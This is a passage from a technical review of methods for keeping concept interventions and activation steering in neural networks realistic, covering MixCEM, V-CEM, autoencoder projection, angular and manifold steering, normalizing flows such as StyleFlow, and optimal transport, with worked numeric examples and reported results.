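H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy H(p) is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1, so the factor 1 − H(p) works as a gate on the residuals. At p = 0.5, the gate is 0 and the residuals disappear. At p = 0.1, the entropy is about 0.47, so the gate is about 0.53 and lets just over half of each residual through.

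To intervene, the user sets p to 1 or 0 in step 5, which selects c⁺ or c⁻. Take a noisy photograph of a bird with black wings, a global embedding e⁺ = (2, 0), and an abnormal residual r⁺ = (3, −4). The vector that f receives after the correction depends on how sure the model was before it:

| Model's own p for "black wings" | Gate | Corrected embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | (3.59, −2.12) |
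| 0.01 | 0.92 | (4.76, −3.68) |

The gate must keep using the model's own p. If it used the user's value, it would open completely, because H(1) = 0, and the corrected embedding would be (5, −4). Every correction would then let the entire abnormal residual through. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues apply the user's value in the mixing step. They intend a correction on an unusual input to make the same change whatever the input, which requires keeping the user's value out of the gate.

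The gate fails in the last row of the table. The model assigns almost no probability to black wings, so the gate stays open and the correction brings in nearly all of the abnormal residual. The gate responds to uncertainty about a concept, which is only a proxy for how unusual the input is. If a branch hides the wings in an otherwise ordinary photograph, p may be near 0.5, and MixCEM then discards a residual that could have been useful.

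The gate also doesn't limit the length of a residual. If noise makes a residual ten times its usual length and the gate is at 0.5, the gated residual is still five times the usual length.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to reduce overconfidence with Platt scaling. After training, they take the logit z of each concept's prediction and replace the probability with

σ(a · z + b)

where σ is the sigmoid function. They fit a and b for each concept on the validation set, with the rest of the model fixed. If a = 0.5 and b = 0, a prediction of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and the gate falls from 0.92 to 0.56. But the validation images are ordinary ones. Probabilities that match the model's error rate on clean photographs may still be far too confident on noisy ones.

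### How MixCEM learns to work without its residuals

Closing the gate would achieve little if f couldn't predict the label from the global embeddings. Training therefore minimises three terms:

loss = label loss + λ_c · concept loss + λ_p · label loss from the global embeddings alone

For the last term, MixCEM uses the true concept values to select the global embeddings and leaves out every residual. A user would produce the same bottleneck by correcting every concept while all the gates were closed. The unedited model may rarely produce this bottleneck, but f is trained on it with every training example.

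MixCEM also uses RandInt and sets randomly chosen residuals to zero during training. To make a prediction, it runs 50 times with different residuals set to zero and averages the results.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied these parts to see which mattered. Giving little weight to the new loss term made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images. With that term, MixCEM responded well to corrections even without the concept loss, and RandInt helped MixCEM less than it had helped the CEM. Removing residuals at random made little difference on the birds with 22 concepts but clearly helped on CelebA. Platt scaling improved results on noisy images, mainly in tasks with few concepts, but worsened results on CelebA.

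None of these tests removes the gate while keeping everything else. The benefit of Platt scaling suggests that the gate has some effect, since better probabilities make it close more reliably. However, the new loss term alone may explain much of the improvement.

### What MixCEM achieved

The researchers used four image datasets. For two of them, the birds and Animals with Attributes 2, they also made harder versions with only a fraction of the concepts. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and its concept labels come from another neural network instead of people. This table gives accuracy on ordinary images with no corrections:

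| Task | CBM | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 71.0% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 56.5% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Animals, 85 concepts | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | 77.0% | 80.1% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| CelebA, 6 concepts | 24.2% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 35.6% |

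MixCEM is slightly less accurate than the CEM on four of the six tasks, though the gap on the full bird task is negligible. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues didn't expect it to be the best model on ordinary images. It is clearly completeness-agnostic. On most tasks, it also predicts the concepts slightly less well than the best model. This gap in concept prediction is largest on the full bird task, where its average concept AUROC is 88.0%, compared with 94.5% for a Hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck.

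On ordinary images, corrections helped MixCEM at least about as much as they helped IntCEM, which trains on simulated series of corrections. On noisy images, MixCEM gained more from corrections than the other models that cope with missing concepts. The differences were largest on the animals with nine concepts, where MixCEM improved on the CEM by up to about 48% and on IntCEM by up to about 41%. In the t-SNE plots, MixCEM's corrected bottlenecks for noisy photographs also appeared to match those for clean ones. IntCEM's bottlenecks came closer to matching than the CEM's, although IntCEM has no gate.

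Without corrections, noise still greatly reduces accuracy. On the bird dataset with 22 concepts, corrupting 5% of the colour values reduced MixCEM's accuracy to 29.7% and the CEM's to 24.1%. Above 10%, MixCEM had no clear advantage until someone corrected its concepts. When concepts were missing, even corrections didn't always restore its accuracy to the level it had reached on clean images.

MixCEM met the bound on accuracy after corrections in most cases. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and a short stretch on CelebA, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels. To estimate the bound, they trained a small network to predict the label from the true concepts, hiding each concept with probability 0.25. As with RandInt at the same probability, training almost never hides half or more of the 112 bird concepts, but most are still hidden after the first few corrections. The network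 therefore has to make predictions far from its training data and may well underestimate what an ideal predictor could do, which would make the bound too easy to meet after a few corrections.

Other shifts gave similar results. When the researchers shrank the test images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than the CEM and IntCEM. In another test, models learned to add handwritten digits and then had to add digits from photographs of house numbers. With all concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's, 7 higher than IntCEM's and 3 higher than ProbCBM's, a model with probabilistic embeddings. The gap to the CEM is weaker evidence for MixCEM than its size suggests, because the researchers found it very difficult to get a CEM to work on this task.

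The exception was a dataset with misleading backgrounds. Each species appears against a typical background in training and a different one in the test. Yellow-headed blackbirds, for example, appear against aircraft carriers in training and saunas in the test. With all 112 concepts labelled and no corrections, ordinary CBMs, Hybrid CBMs and ProbCBMs did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. With fewer concepts, MixCEM was best, and after every correction it was more than 10 points ahead of IntCEM. A new background may not make the model less certain about the wings, so the gate may stay open.

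### V-CEM

When a concept is corrected, the variational concept embedding model (V-CEM) of De Santis and colleagues replaces its embedding with a learned centre that does not depend on the input. The model therefore needs no gate to detect unusual inputs.

The model's assumptions explain why this centre should suit f. De Santis and colleagues assume that the input determines each concept's value, the value determines the embedding, and the embeddings determine the label. They give each concept's embedding a Gaussian prior that doesn't depend on the input. The prior has variance 1 in every direction around a learned centre, which is μ⁺ for "present" and μ⁻ for "absent".

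In practice, V-CEM's embeddings do depend on the input. A network q takes the input and the concept's value and outputs a Gaussian of its own, with mean μ̂ and variances σ². The model draws the embedding from this Gaussian. In the language of variational inference, q is an approximate posterior. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the concepts c and the label y:

log p(c, y | x) ≥ log p(c | x) + E_q[ log p(y | embeddings) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

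The first two terms on the right reward correct concepts and a correct label. The last is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. For each concept it equals

½ · Σ [ (μ̂ − μ)² + σ² − 1 − log σ² ]

where the sum runs over the numbers in the embedding and μ is the centre for the concept's value. It is zero when q matches the prior exactly, in which case the embedding contains nothing about the photograph except the concept's value.

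The network can still add such information if this lowers the label loss enough to offset the larger divergence. If q keeps its variances at 1 but moves its mean a distance of 2 from the centre, the divergence is ½ · 2² = 2. De Santis and colleagues multiply the divergence by 0.05 and the label loss by 0.1, so the move adds 0.1 to the total loss and is worthwhile only if it lowers the label loss by more than 1. A drop of 1 means multiplying the probability of the correct label by about 2.7. A larger weight on the divergence makes V-CEM behave more like a scalar CBM, and a weight of zero makes it behave like a CEM. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a similar penalty but fixes the centres, at 3 and −3 for a binary concept, instead of learning them.

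If a user corrects every concept, f receives only these centres, so the bottleneck is the same for a clean photograph and a noisy one, as in a scalar CBM.

The centre of the prior is its most probable point but not a typical one. De Santis and colleagues use embeddings with 16 numbers, and a random draw from the Gaussian prior usually lands about 4 units from its centre. Fewer than one draw in ten million lands within 1 unit. But V-CEM also makes random interventions during training, so f is trained on the centres as well as on the draws around them.

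### What V-CEM discards

Replacing an embedding with a constant removes all its information about the particular input. In the face task of De Santis and colleagues, the seven concepts are attributes such as smiling and having no beard, while the label depends on whether the person is male and has wavy or black hair. A CBM reaches about 50% on this task and V-CEM reaches 64.5%, so V-CEM's embeddings presumably contain information about hair. If a user corrects all seven concepts, this information is lost, and two people with the same seven attributes get the same prediction even if one has black hair and the other is blond.

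MixCEM can keep such information on an ordinary photograph, where the gate is mostly open, but the gate may also stay open when it shouldn't. V-CEM avoids this risk but loses the information for every corrected concept.

The experiments with V-CEM don't show how large this loss can be, because De Santis and colleagues corrected only the concepts the model got wrong. V-CEM predicts 83% of the face concepts correctly on clean photographs, so correcting every mistake replaces only about 1.2 of the seven embeddings on average. The others can still contain information about hair. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed stable under these corrections, but it may not if a user also confirms the concepts the model got right.

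To create unusual inputs, the researchers blended each input x with Gaussian noise ε:

x̃ = (1 − θ) · x + θ · ε

The experiments covered five tasks, two with handwritten digits, one with faces and two with written reviews. The noise level θ ranged from 0, which leaves the input unchanged, to 1, which leaves only noise. The CEM barely responded to corrections on noisy inputs. V-CEM responded about as well as scalar CBMs, and better than ProbCBM on every task except film reviews.

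De Santis and colleagues attribute this to tighter clusters of embeddings, which they measure with a silhouette score. The score approaches 1 when the embeddings for "present" and "absent" form compact, well-separated groups. V-CEM scores higher than the CEM on all five tasks. It scores 0.98 on telling even digits from odd ones, almost the same as a CBM, but only 0.41 on faces, closer to the CEM's 0.32 than to the CBM's 0.73. The embeddings also seem to add the most to the concepts on the faces task, so f may have learned to rely on information that a centre lacks.

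These results support the leakage-poisoning study on a different set of tasks, including text, and with a different kind of noise. The two groups aren't entirely separate, since Gabriele Ciravegna worked on both V-CEM and the original CEM. The evidence that each remedy works comes from its designers, and neither study compares MixCEM with V-CEM. De Santis and colleagues note that they tested only random noise. Blurred images and misleading backgrounds, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did test, might affect V-CEM differently.

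Both methods depend on a person who can still recognise the concepts. If noise hides the wings from her too, she can't correct their colour, and an abnormal embedding may remain in the bottleneck. V-CEM also has no way to flag unusual inputs for her. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes using a detector to discard such inputs instead. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left one model that does this, GlanceNet, out of their comparison because users can't intervene once its detector has flagged an input.

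## Autoencoders and fitted surfaces

A generative prior can correct edits to a network that was not designed or fine-tuned for editing. The simplest priors describe only a surface that natural activations lie near.

### Projecting an edit with an autoencoder

Researchers can correct edits with an autoencoder by training an encoder e and a decoder d to reconstruct a layer's natural activations h with low squared error. They can then either add αv to the activation before encoding it, which gives h′ = d(e(h + αv)), or shift the code e(h) by Δ, which gives h′ = d(e(h) + Δ). The later layers receive h′ instead of h.

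A decoder that receives a code of k numbers can produce at most a k-dimensional surface. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) uses an autoencoder to approximate the surface of natural images around a given photograph, because nobody knows the surface's exact shape. Suppose an autoencoder compresses an activation of 4,096 numbers into a code of 64. If a steering vector pushes partly in a direction in which natural activations never vary, a good code won't include that part, and the decoded activation will lack it.

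A narrow code also loses real information. For example, when the encoder and decoder are linear, the best code keeps only the 64 directions in which natural activations vary most, known as principal components, and decoding sets every other direction to its average. A concept that accounts for 0.01% of the variance can disappear with almost no increase in reconstruction error, even if the label depends on it. Reconstruction alone can therefore do harm, and Grant and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder moved activations away from the natural distribution even without a change of concept.

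One remedy is to add back whatever the autoencoder lost on the original activation:

h′ = d(e(h) + Δ) + [h − d(e(h))]

When Δ = 0, this leaves h unchanged. But the bracketed remainder comes from the original state and may not fit the edited one. For example, if the edit changes a bird's wings from red to black in the code, the remainder may still contain traces of the red wings.

The decoder can also fail. It returns an activation for any code, but it was trained only on codes of natural activations. Other codes are hard to avoid, as the circle of radius 1 from the earlier example shows. If the code is a single number, any continuous encoder must give some pair of opposite points the same code. The decoder then returns the same output for both, and the output with the smallest squared error is their average, the centre of the circle. With two numbers, the encoder can give every point its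 own code. The natural codes can then form a loop, but a shift Δ may land inside the loop, where the decoder had no training examples.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem with a language model. Their decoder tended to produce activation vectors that were too short, which suppressed the model's behaviour instead of steering it. They added a loss that re-encodes each decoded activation and penalises any difference from the original code.

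### Returning to the surface and moving along it

Even a perfect projection can change things that the user wanted to keep. On the circle, the concept is present when the first coordinate is positive, and steering moved the state (−0.8, 0.6) to (1.2, 0.6), which is off the circle. The nearest point on the circle lies in the same direction from the centre, so projection divides both coordinates by the state's length of 1.342:

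(1.2, 0.6) / 1.342 ≈ (0.894, 0.447)

The result is realistic and the concept is still present, but the second coordinate has fallen from 0.6 to 0.447, a change the user didn't request. If that coordinate encodes beak length, correcting the wings has also shortened the beak.

Moving along the circle from (−0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.6) makes the concept present and leaves the second coordinate at 0.6. Both edits end on the surface, but projection moves to the nearest point on it, even if that changes other concepts.

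Projection can also undo an edit. If the concept counted as present only when the first coordinate exceeded 0.9, the steered state would have met this condition until it was projected.

Editing along a surface requires more knowledge than projecting onto it. The researcher needs coordinates for the surface that separate the target concept from everything else, which may not exist. For example, no point on the circle has a first coordinate of 0.5 and a second of 0.6, so a researcher who wants both must give up one or accept an unrealistic state.

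### Rotation and the length of an activation

The simplest surface to keep activations on is a sphere, which contains all vectors of a given length. Rotating an activation towards a concept direction keeps it on the sphere because rotation preserves its length.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a fixed plane and give two reasons for preferring this to adding a vector. First, activations tend to get longer in later layers, so a coefficient that suits one layer may be far too small for a later one, whereas an angle doesn't depend on the activation's length. Second, many current language models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward block, so these blocks receive only its direction.

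A formula shows what rotation does to the rest of an activation. Let s be the concept direction, with length 1, let r be the length of h, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Let v be the direction of whatever remains of h after removing its component along s. Rotating h until the cosine equals a target γ gives

h′ = r · (γ · s + √(1 − γ²) · v)

If s = (1, 0) and the starting point is (−0.8, 0.6), then γ = 0.8 gives (0.8, 0.6), the ideal edit from before. Raising γ to 0.95 gives (0.95, 0.31), roughly halving the second coordinate. In a large network, v contains everything about the token except this one concept, and strong rotation shrinks all of it.

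Adding a multiple of s, with the multiple chosen separately for each token, can produce the same angle. This leaves the component perpendicular to s unchanged but makes the whole activation longer. If h starts perpendicular to s and γ is 0.7, rotation shrinks that component to 71% of its original size, while addition makes the activation 1.4 times as long.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the length of an activation carries information about a concept. They used seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and one dataset for truthfulness, one for toxicity and two for sentiment. Probes did about as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes that received only the length did little better than guessing. So these concepts seem to be encoded in the activation's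 direction.

Length still affected how well the steered models predicted ordinary text, measured by perplexity on Wikipedia passages (lower is better). Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the rotated activation by a factor β, which changes its length but not its direction. At the strongest setting, γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Modest increases in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect. Since 20% was the largest increase they tried, the best value may be higher.

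They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for the rest of the context. In models like Llama, the next block receives the same rescaled input whatever the activation's length, so the benefit must come from what later layers add to the activation. The same additions change a short vector's direction more than a long one's.

Keeping an activation's length fixed thus doesn't guarantee that the activation stays realistic. Natural activations don't lie exactly on a sphere, since their lengths are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen but vary much more in Gemma. A sphere is also a very weak constraint, because it removes only one of 4,096 dimensions, and natural activations may occupy a tiny part of the remaining space. Fixing the length also doesn't determine which direction to turn the activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026)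 tests a rotation that turns an activation less if it already points towards the concept, and finds that the directions that steer well still differ from those that suit a probe.

### Fitting a curve through an ordered concept

When a concept has many ordered values, researchers can fit a much tighter surface. Wurgaft and colleagues do this for Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Their method, manifold steering, works on the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32:

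1. Reduce the activations for all the questions to their 64 main principal components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point for each day.
3. Fit a smooth curve, a cubic spline, that passes exactly through these points in order. For days and months the curve closes into a loop, while for letters and ages it has two ends.
4. To steer from one day to another, move along the curve. At each step, replace the 64 components with the values on the curve and leave the rest of the activation as it was.

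Steering from Monday to Thursday this way makes Tuesday, then Wednesday, the most likely answer along the route. When steering follows a straight line between the averages, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint the model sometimes gives more probability to unrelated words than to any single value of the concept.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues also fit a curve through the model's average natural answers. Each answer is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. For an answer p during steering and an answer q on this curve, the distance is

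−log Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ)

The distance is 0 when the model's answer distribution matches q. If the model splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday and q puts all of its probability on Monday, the distance is −log √0.5 ≈ 0.35. The naturalness energy of a path is the sum of the distances to the nearest q over 50 steps, so a lower energy means more natural answers.

| Task | Questions | Energy, straight line | Energy, fitted curve |
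|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The fitted curve does better than the straight line on every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because manifold steering changes 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's own activation, whereas the straight-line method replaces all 4,096 numbers with a point between two averages. Some of the advantage may come from keeping the rest of the activation.

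Oozeer and colleagues later compared the straight line and the curve within the same 64 components, and the advantage almost disappeared. On days of the week, the line scored 0.1014 and the curve 0.1011 (their scale differs from the one in the table). The curve was slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. This doesn't cleanly refute the earlier result, because a day of the week was the model's top answer at only 4 to 5% of the steps along either path, so neither path steered the model much. They also used the instruction-tuned version of Llama and added many paraphrases of each question.

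An experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues gives better evidence for the activation curve. They start with a straight line between two averages and adjust the activations along it until the model's answers follow the curve of natural answers. The search doesn't use the activation curve, but it finds paths that resemble it. On a measure that equals 1 when a path lies exactly on the activation curve, these paths scored 0.77 for days, compared with 0.42 for a straight line in the same 64 components. Ages gave the weakest result, 0.47 compared with 0.24.

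For three of the four tasks, the researchers added a small penalty on unusual activation lengths to keep this search from taking a shortcut through very long activations. The naturalness energy measures only the answers, and natural answers evidently don't guarantee natural activations.

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a two-dimensional surface. They placed 25 arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and showed Llama a random walk of 2,048 words over it. After this much context, the model's activations reflect the layout of the grid. Moving along one direction of the fitted surface changed the model's row in the grid and left its column almost unchanged, and moving along the other direction did the reverse. By contrast, when projection was used on the circle, changing one property also changed the other. The surface's directions matched the grid's rows and columns because the researchers knew the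 grid and supplied each word's position when they fitted the surface.

The method also works outside language. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, straight-line edits of the car's position produced blurred or uncertain positions halfway, while edits along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) fits a cruder curve for concepts such as temperature and hue by sorting the values into 5 to 10 bins, averaging the activations in each, and joining neighbouring averages with straight segments.

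### An autoencoder trained on the model's outputs

To fit the spline, someone has to label each question with its answer, put the answers in order and decide whether the curve closes. Oozeer and colleagues try to learn the geometry without this, using an autoencoder whose code has to preserve distances. For two prompts i and j, let pᵢ and pⱼ be the model's probabilities for the concept's words, such as the seven days, plus one entry for all other words. The distance between the two answers is

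dᵢⱼ = (1/√2) · ‖√pᵢ − √pⱼ‖

Training pushes the distance between the two activations' codes towards dᵢⱼ, so activations with similar answers get similar codes. Two further losses penalize errors in reconstructing the activations and in reproducing the answers.

Oozeer and colleagues call the method label-free because training needs no labeled prompts, but someone still has to list the concept's words in advance. The tests also use labels, since every path runs from one class average to another.

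In the version that worked best, steering uses the encoder as a kind of ruler. The researchers place 50 points on a straight line between two averages, in the full space of 4,096 dimensions. They then move these points to make the path as short as possible, where the length of a step from h to h + δ is

√( ‖J · δ‖² + ε · ‖δ‖² )

J is the matrix of the encoder's partial derivatives at h, so the first term measures how much the step changes the code, and therefore roughly how much it changes the answer. The second term, with a small ε, adds a little length for any movement. Neither term penalises leaving the region of natural activations. A detour through strange activations adds almost no length if the code barely changes, so the method can favour paths that give natural answers but pass through unnatural states.

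The following table compares the learned path with the two simpler ones. The straight line and the spline end at the same points, so their final probabilities are the same.

| | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Energy, spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Energy, learned path | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Final probability of the target, straight line and spline | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
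| Final probability of the target, learned path | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |

The learned path always gives the target more probability than the simpler paths do, but its intermediate answers are more natural only for days and months. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the simpler paths look natural on the larger tasks because they mostly fail to steer. That explanation doesn't fit ages well, because the simpler paths also ended with the correct age as the model's top answer for every pair tested. The learned path also passed through only 14% of the ages in between, compared with 95% for the spline.

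This comparison is unbalanced in the opposite direction from Wurgaft and colleagues'. The new method replaces the whole activation, while the straight line and the spline change only 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the stronger steering. They did not include a straight line in the full space as a control, but name it as a follow-up.

They checked the encoder against an exact calculation for days of the week, differentiating through the network's last layers instead of the encoder. The two paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This agreement is not necessarily strong support for the encoder, because both searches start from the same straight line and would also agree if neither moved far from it.

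Ordinary autoencoders gave the most discouraging result. Oozeer and colleagues trained one on the 64 components with reconstruction loss alone, and others that also had to preserve distances. In all 22 runs on days and months, the paths were practically no better than a straight line. For days, the plain autoencoder's path had an energy of 0.0995, the same as the straight line's in that comparison.

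The paths share endpoints, so the autoencoders can't have caused the failure at the end. The researchers argue that combining a class average in 64 components with the rest of another prompt's activation doesn't produce a state that the model would naturally produce for the target day. The rest may still carry information about the original answer, as with the bird whose code indicates black wings while the rest suggests red. These runs tested only paths between averages, so they don't rule out the simpler use of an autoencoder, which is to correct a steered state by encoding and decoding it.

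### From ordered concepts to binary ones

Most concepts in a bird or X-ray classifier are binary. Such a concept has only two class averages, and the smoothest curve through two points is a straight line, so the spline for "black wings" alone would be straight. The spline can trace a loop through the days of the week and a curve through the ages because those concepts have seven and 91 values.

The path also matters little when a person corrects a binary concept, because the later layers receive only the final state. The naturalness energy mostly scores the intermediate states, so it would be more relevant to partial corrections, such as a doctor's judgement that a fracture is 60% likely, but neither study tested these.

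Both studies steer towards class averages and largely leave aside what this does to an individual input. Moving a photograph's activation to the average for black-winged birds would overwrite much of the information about that particular bird, much as V-CEM's constant centres do. The grid experiment comes closest to what a user needs, because it changed one property and preserved another. But it had only two properties, with an average for each of their 25 combinations. Ten binary concepts already have 1,024 combinations, and most combinations of the bird concepts never occur in the data, so they have no average to steer towards.

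Wurgaft and colleagues note that in their language tasks the concept is the answer, so its geometry shows directly in the output. They haven't tested abstract concepts such as sycophancy. They also haven't tried editing intermediate quantities, such as an object's shape in a network that predicts the object's weight, and leave this for future work. Correcting wing colour to improve a prediction of species is one such edit.

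The finding about length carries over more easily because Aparin and Gaintseva's concepts were already binary. The difference between projecting onto a surface and moving along it also carries over more easily, because it depends on the geometry rather than on how many values a concept has.

If the states for "present" and "absent" form two separate clusters with almost nothing between them, it makes sense to jump from one to the other rather than follow a path through the gap. We then have to decide where in the second cluster this particular input should land. A fitted surface helps little with this, because points on it count as equally good whether they lie in a crowded or an empty part of the cluster.

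## Normalizing flows and flow matching

A normalizing flow is an invertible map T from natural activations to a standard Gaussian. It gives every activation an exact density, so it can distinguish regions where natural activations are common from regions where they are rare. Suppose an activation is a single number h that, for inputs without the concept, follows a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The flow is then T(h) = 2(h + 1), the number of standard deviations h lies above the mean. The determinant of T's Jacobian, which measures how much the map stretches space, is 2, so the density at h is twice the standard Gaussian density at T(h). This density is 0.48 at h = −0.5 but only 0.0003 at h = 1.

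Modeling real activations takes a stack of many such maps, trained to give natural activations a high average log-density. *Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as finding expressive layers whose inverse and determinant take little computation. For an unrestricted map on 4,096 numbers, one determinant takes on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion, operations. A common solution is the coupling layer, which leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. Inverting the layer means recomputing the scale and shift from the unchanged half and undoing them. The log-determinant is the sum of the logs of the scales.

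A flow can help with concept edits in two ways. One is to penalise improbable results, for example by adding a realism term to Laguna and colleagues' search for an edited activation z′:

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′) − μ · log p(z′)

where μ sets the weight on realism. If p describes all natural activations, this only makes the state typical overall. Making it typical for the concept requires a flow that also takes the concept values as input. A very large μ would pull every edit towards the densest point, which in many dimensions is not a typical one.

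The other way is to edit on the Gaussian side and map the result back. This is useful only if neighbouring points there correspond to similar activations. *Transflow Learning* (2019) reports that this holds in practice for flows on data, even for inputs the flow has not seen, provided they are not extremely unnatural. It therefore seems safer to map the original activation to the Gaussian and edit it there than to steer first and rely on the flow to map the result correctly.

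### StyleFlow

Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, applied the second approach to StyleGAN, a network that turns a vector w of 512 numbers into a realistic image of a face. They generated 10,000 faces and used other networks to describe each with 17 numbers for attributes such as age, expression, head pose and lighting. They then trained a conditional flow Φ, which maps Gaussian noise to vectors w that have given attributes. An edit takes two steps:

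1. Estimate the face's current attributes a₀ and run the flow backwards to get z₀ = Φ⁻¹(w₀, a₀).
2. Change an attribute, such as age from 20 to 60, and run the flow forwards to get w′ = Φ(z₀, a′).

The Gaussian noise z₀ represents everything about the face that the attributes leave out. This suggests that an edited input should land at the point in its new cluster that has the same z₀ as the original.

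Their flow is continuous. A neural network supplies a velocity at each point and time, and a numerical solver follows that velocity instead of applying a stack of layers. Solving backwards in time inverts the map. A matrix trace replaces the determinant and requires much less computation.

Abdal and colleagues changed the pose, lighting and expression, one after another, of each face. They compared the results with those of three methods that add a fixed direction for each attribute. FID measures how far the feature statistics of the edited images are from those of the test images, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of faces that a recognition network still matched to the original person.

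| Method | FID | Same person |
|---|---|---|
| Image2StyleGAN | 82.49 | 0% |
| InterfaceGAN | 67.08 | 30% |
| GANSpace | 64.69 | 55% |
| StyleFlow | 53.15 | 95% |

The researchers set the strength of the other methods' edits by hand, so the comparison depends partly on how well they matched the strengths. StyleFlow also has a final step outside the flow. StyleGAN uses w at 18 points in the network, and StyleFlow inserts the new vector only at some of them, such as two for expression. When the researchers left out this step, the recognition network still matched 90% of faces.

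Abdal and colleagues argue that the flow forces edited vectors to stay in the distribution. This claim is too strong for the full method, because the generator receives a mixture of old and new vectors, and the flow was trained only on single vectors. They acknowledge that the vector they find for a real photograph may already lie outside the distribution.

High likelihood doesn't guarantee that z₀ keeps its meaning when an attribute changes. A standard Gaussian is unchanged by rotation, so a flow could rotate the noise for 60-year-olds and fit the data equally well, but changing a face's age to 60 would then produce a different person. Using one smooth network for all ages presumably discourages this. Labels for other attributes also help. When the researchers trained a flow with only gender labels, changing a face's gender also changed its age.

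### Holes and separate clusters

A normalizing flow is continuous in both directions, so it can bend and stretch a region but can't tear it or glue parts together. Because a Gaussian covers all of space in one piece, a flow can't map it exactly onto natural activations that form two separate clusters or a loop around an empty centre.

Suppose that half of the natural states lie between −1.1 and −0.9 and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. The map from the Gaussian to these states has to pass through every value in between. If its slope never exceeds 20, a stretch of the Gaussian at least 0.09 wide maps into the gap of 1.8. A stretch of that width in the middle of the Gaussian contains about 3.6% of the probability, so about 3.6% of generated states fall where no natural state does. A steeper map reduces this share, but then a tiny step on the Gaussian side can move a state from one cluster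 to the other.

Conditioning on the concept helps when the clusters correspond to its values. If the concept is absent in one cluster and present in the other, a conditional flow can map the whole Gaussian to either cluster. Conditioning would also remove the hole in the earlier circle example, because the states with the concept present form the right half of the circle, which is an arc with no hole. Gaps between states with the same concept value remain a problem.

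Little or no published work seems to fit a normalizing flow to the natural activations of a classifier or language model in order to correct concept edits. The closest examples edit the codes of text autoencoders. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) builds an autoencoder around a fixed language model, uses a flow to map its codes to a simpler space, applies the control there and maps the result back. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) attaches a flow made of coupling layers to a frozen sentence autoencoder. In both cases, the flow models purpose-built codes, so a realistic code doesn't guarantee that the language model's own activations are realistic.

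### Moving one distribution onto another

If the only goal is to turn "absent" states into "present" ones, one can learn the map between the two distributions directly. Return to the activation that is a single number, with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5 when the concept is absent. Suppose that it has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 when the concept is present. The map

h′ = 2 + 2(h + 1)

places each state as many standard deviations from the new mean as it was from the old one. It sends −0.5 to 3 and −2 to 0. A steering vector computed from the difference in means adds 3 instead, which sends −0.5 to 2.5 and −2 to 1. The steered states have the right mean but only half the natural spread.

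This does little harm here, since the steered states all fall in the dense part of the target distribution. Removing the concept does more. Subtracting 3 from the "present" states gives them a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, whereas natural states without the concept have a standard deviation of 0.5. About 32% of the steered states lie more than two natural standard deviations from the mean, compared with under 5% of natural states.

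The map 2 − 2(h + 1) would also produce the right mean and spread, but it reverses the order of the states. Optimal transport excludes it by looking for the map that turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. In one dimension, when movement is measured by squared distance, this map always preserves the order.

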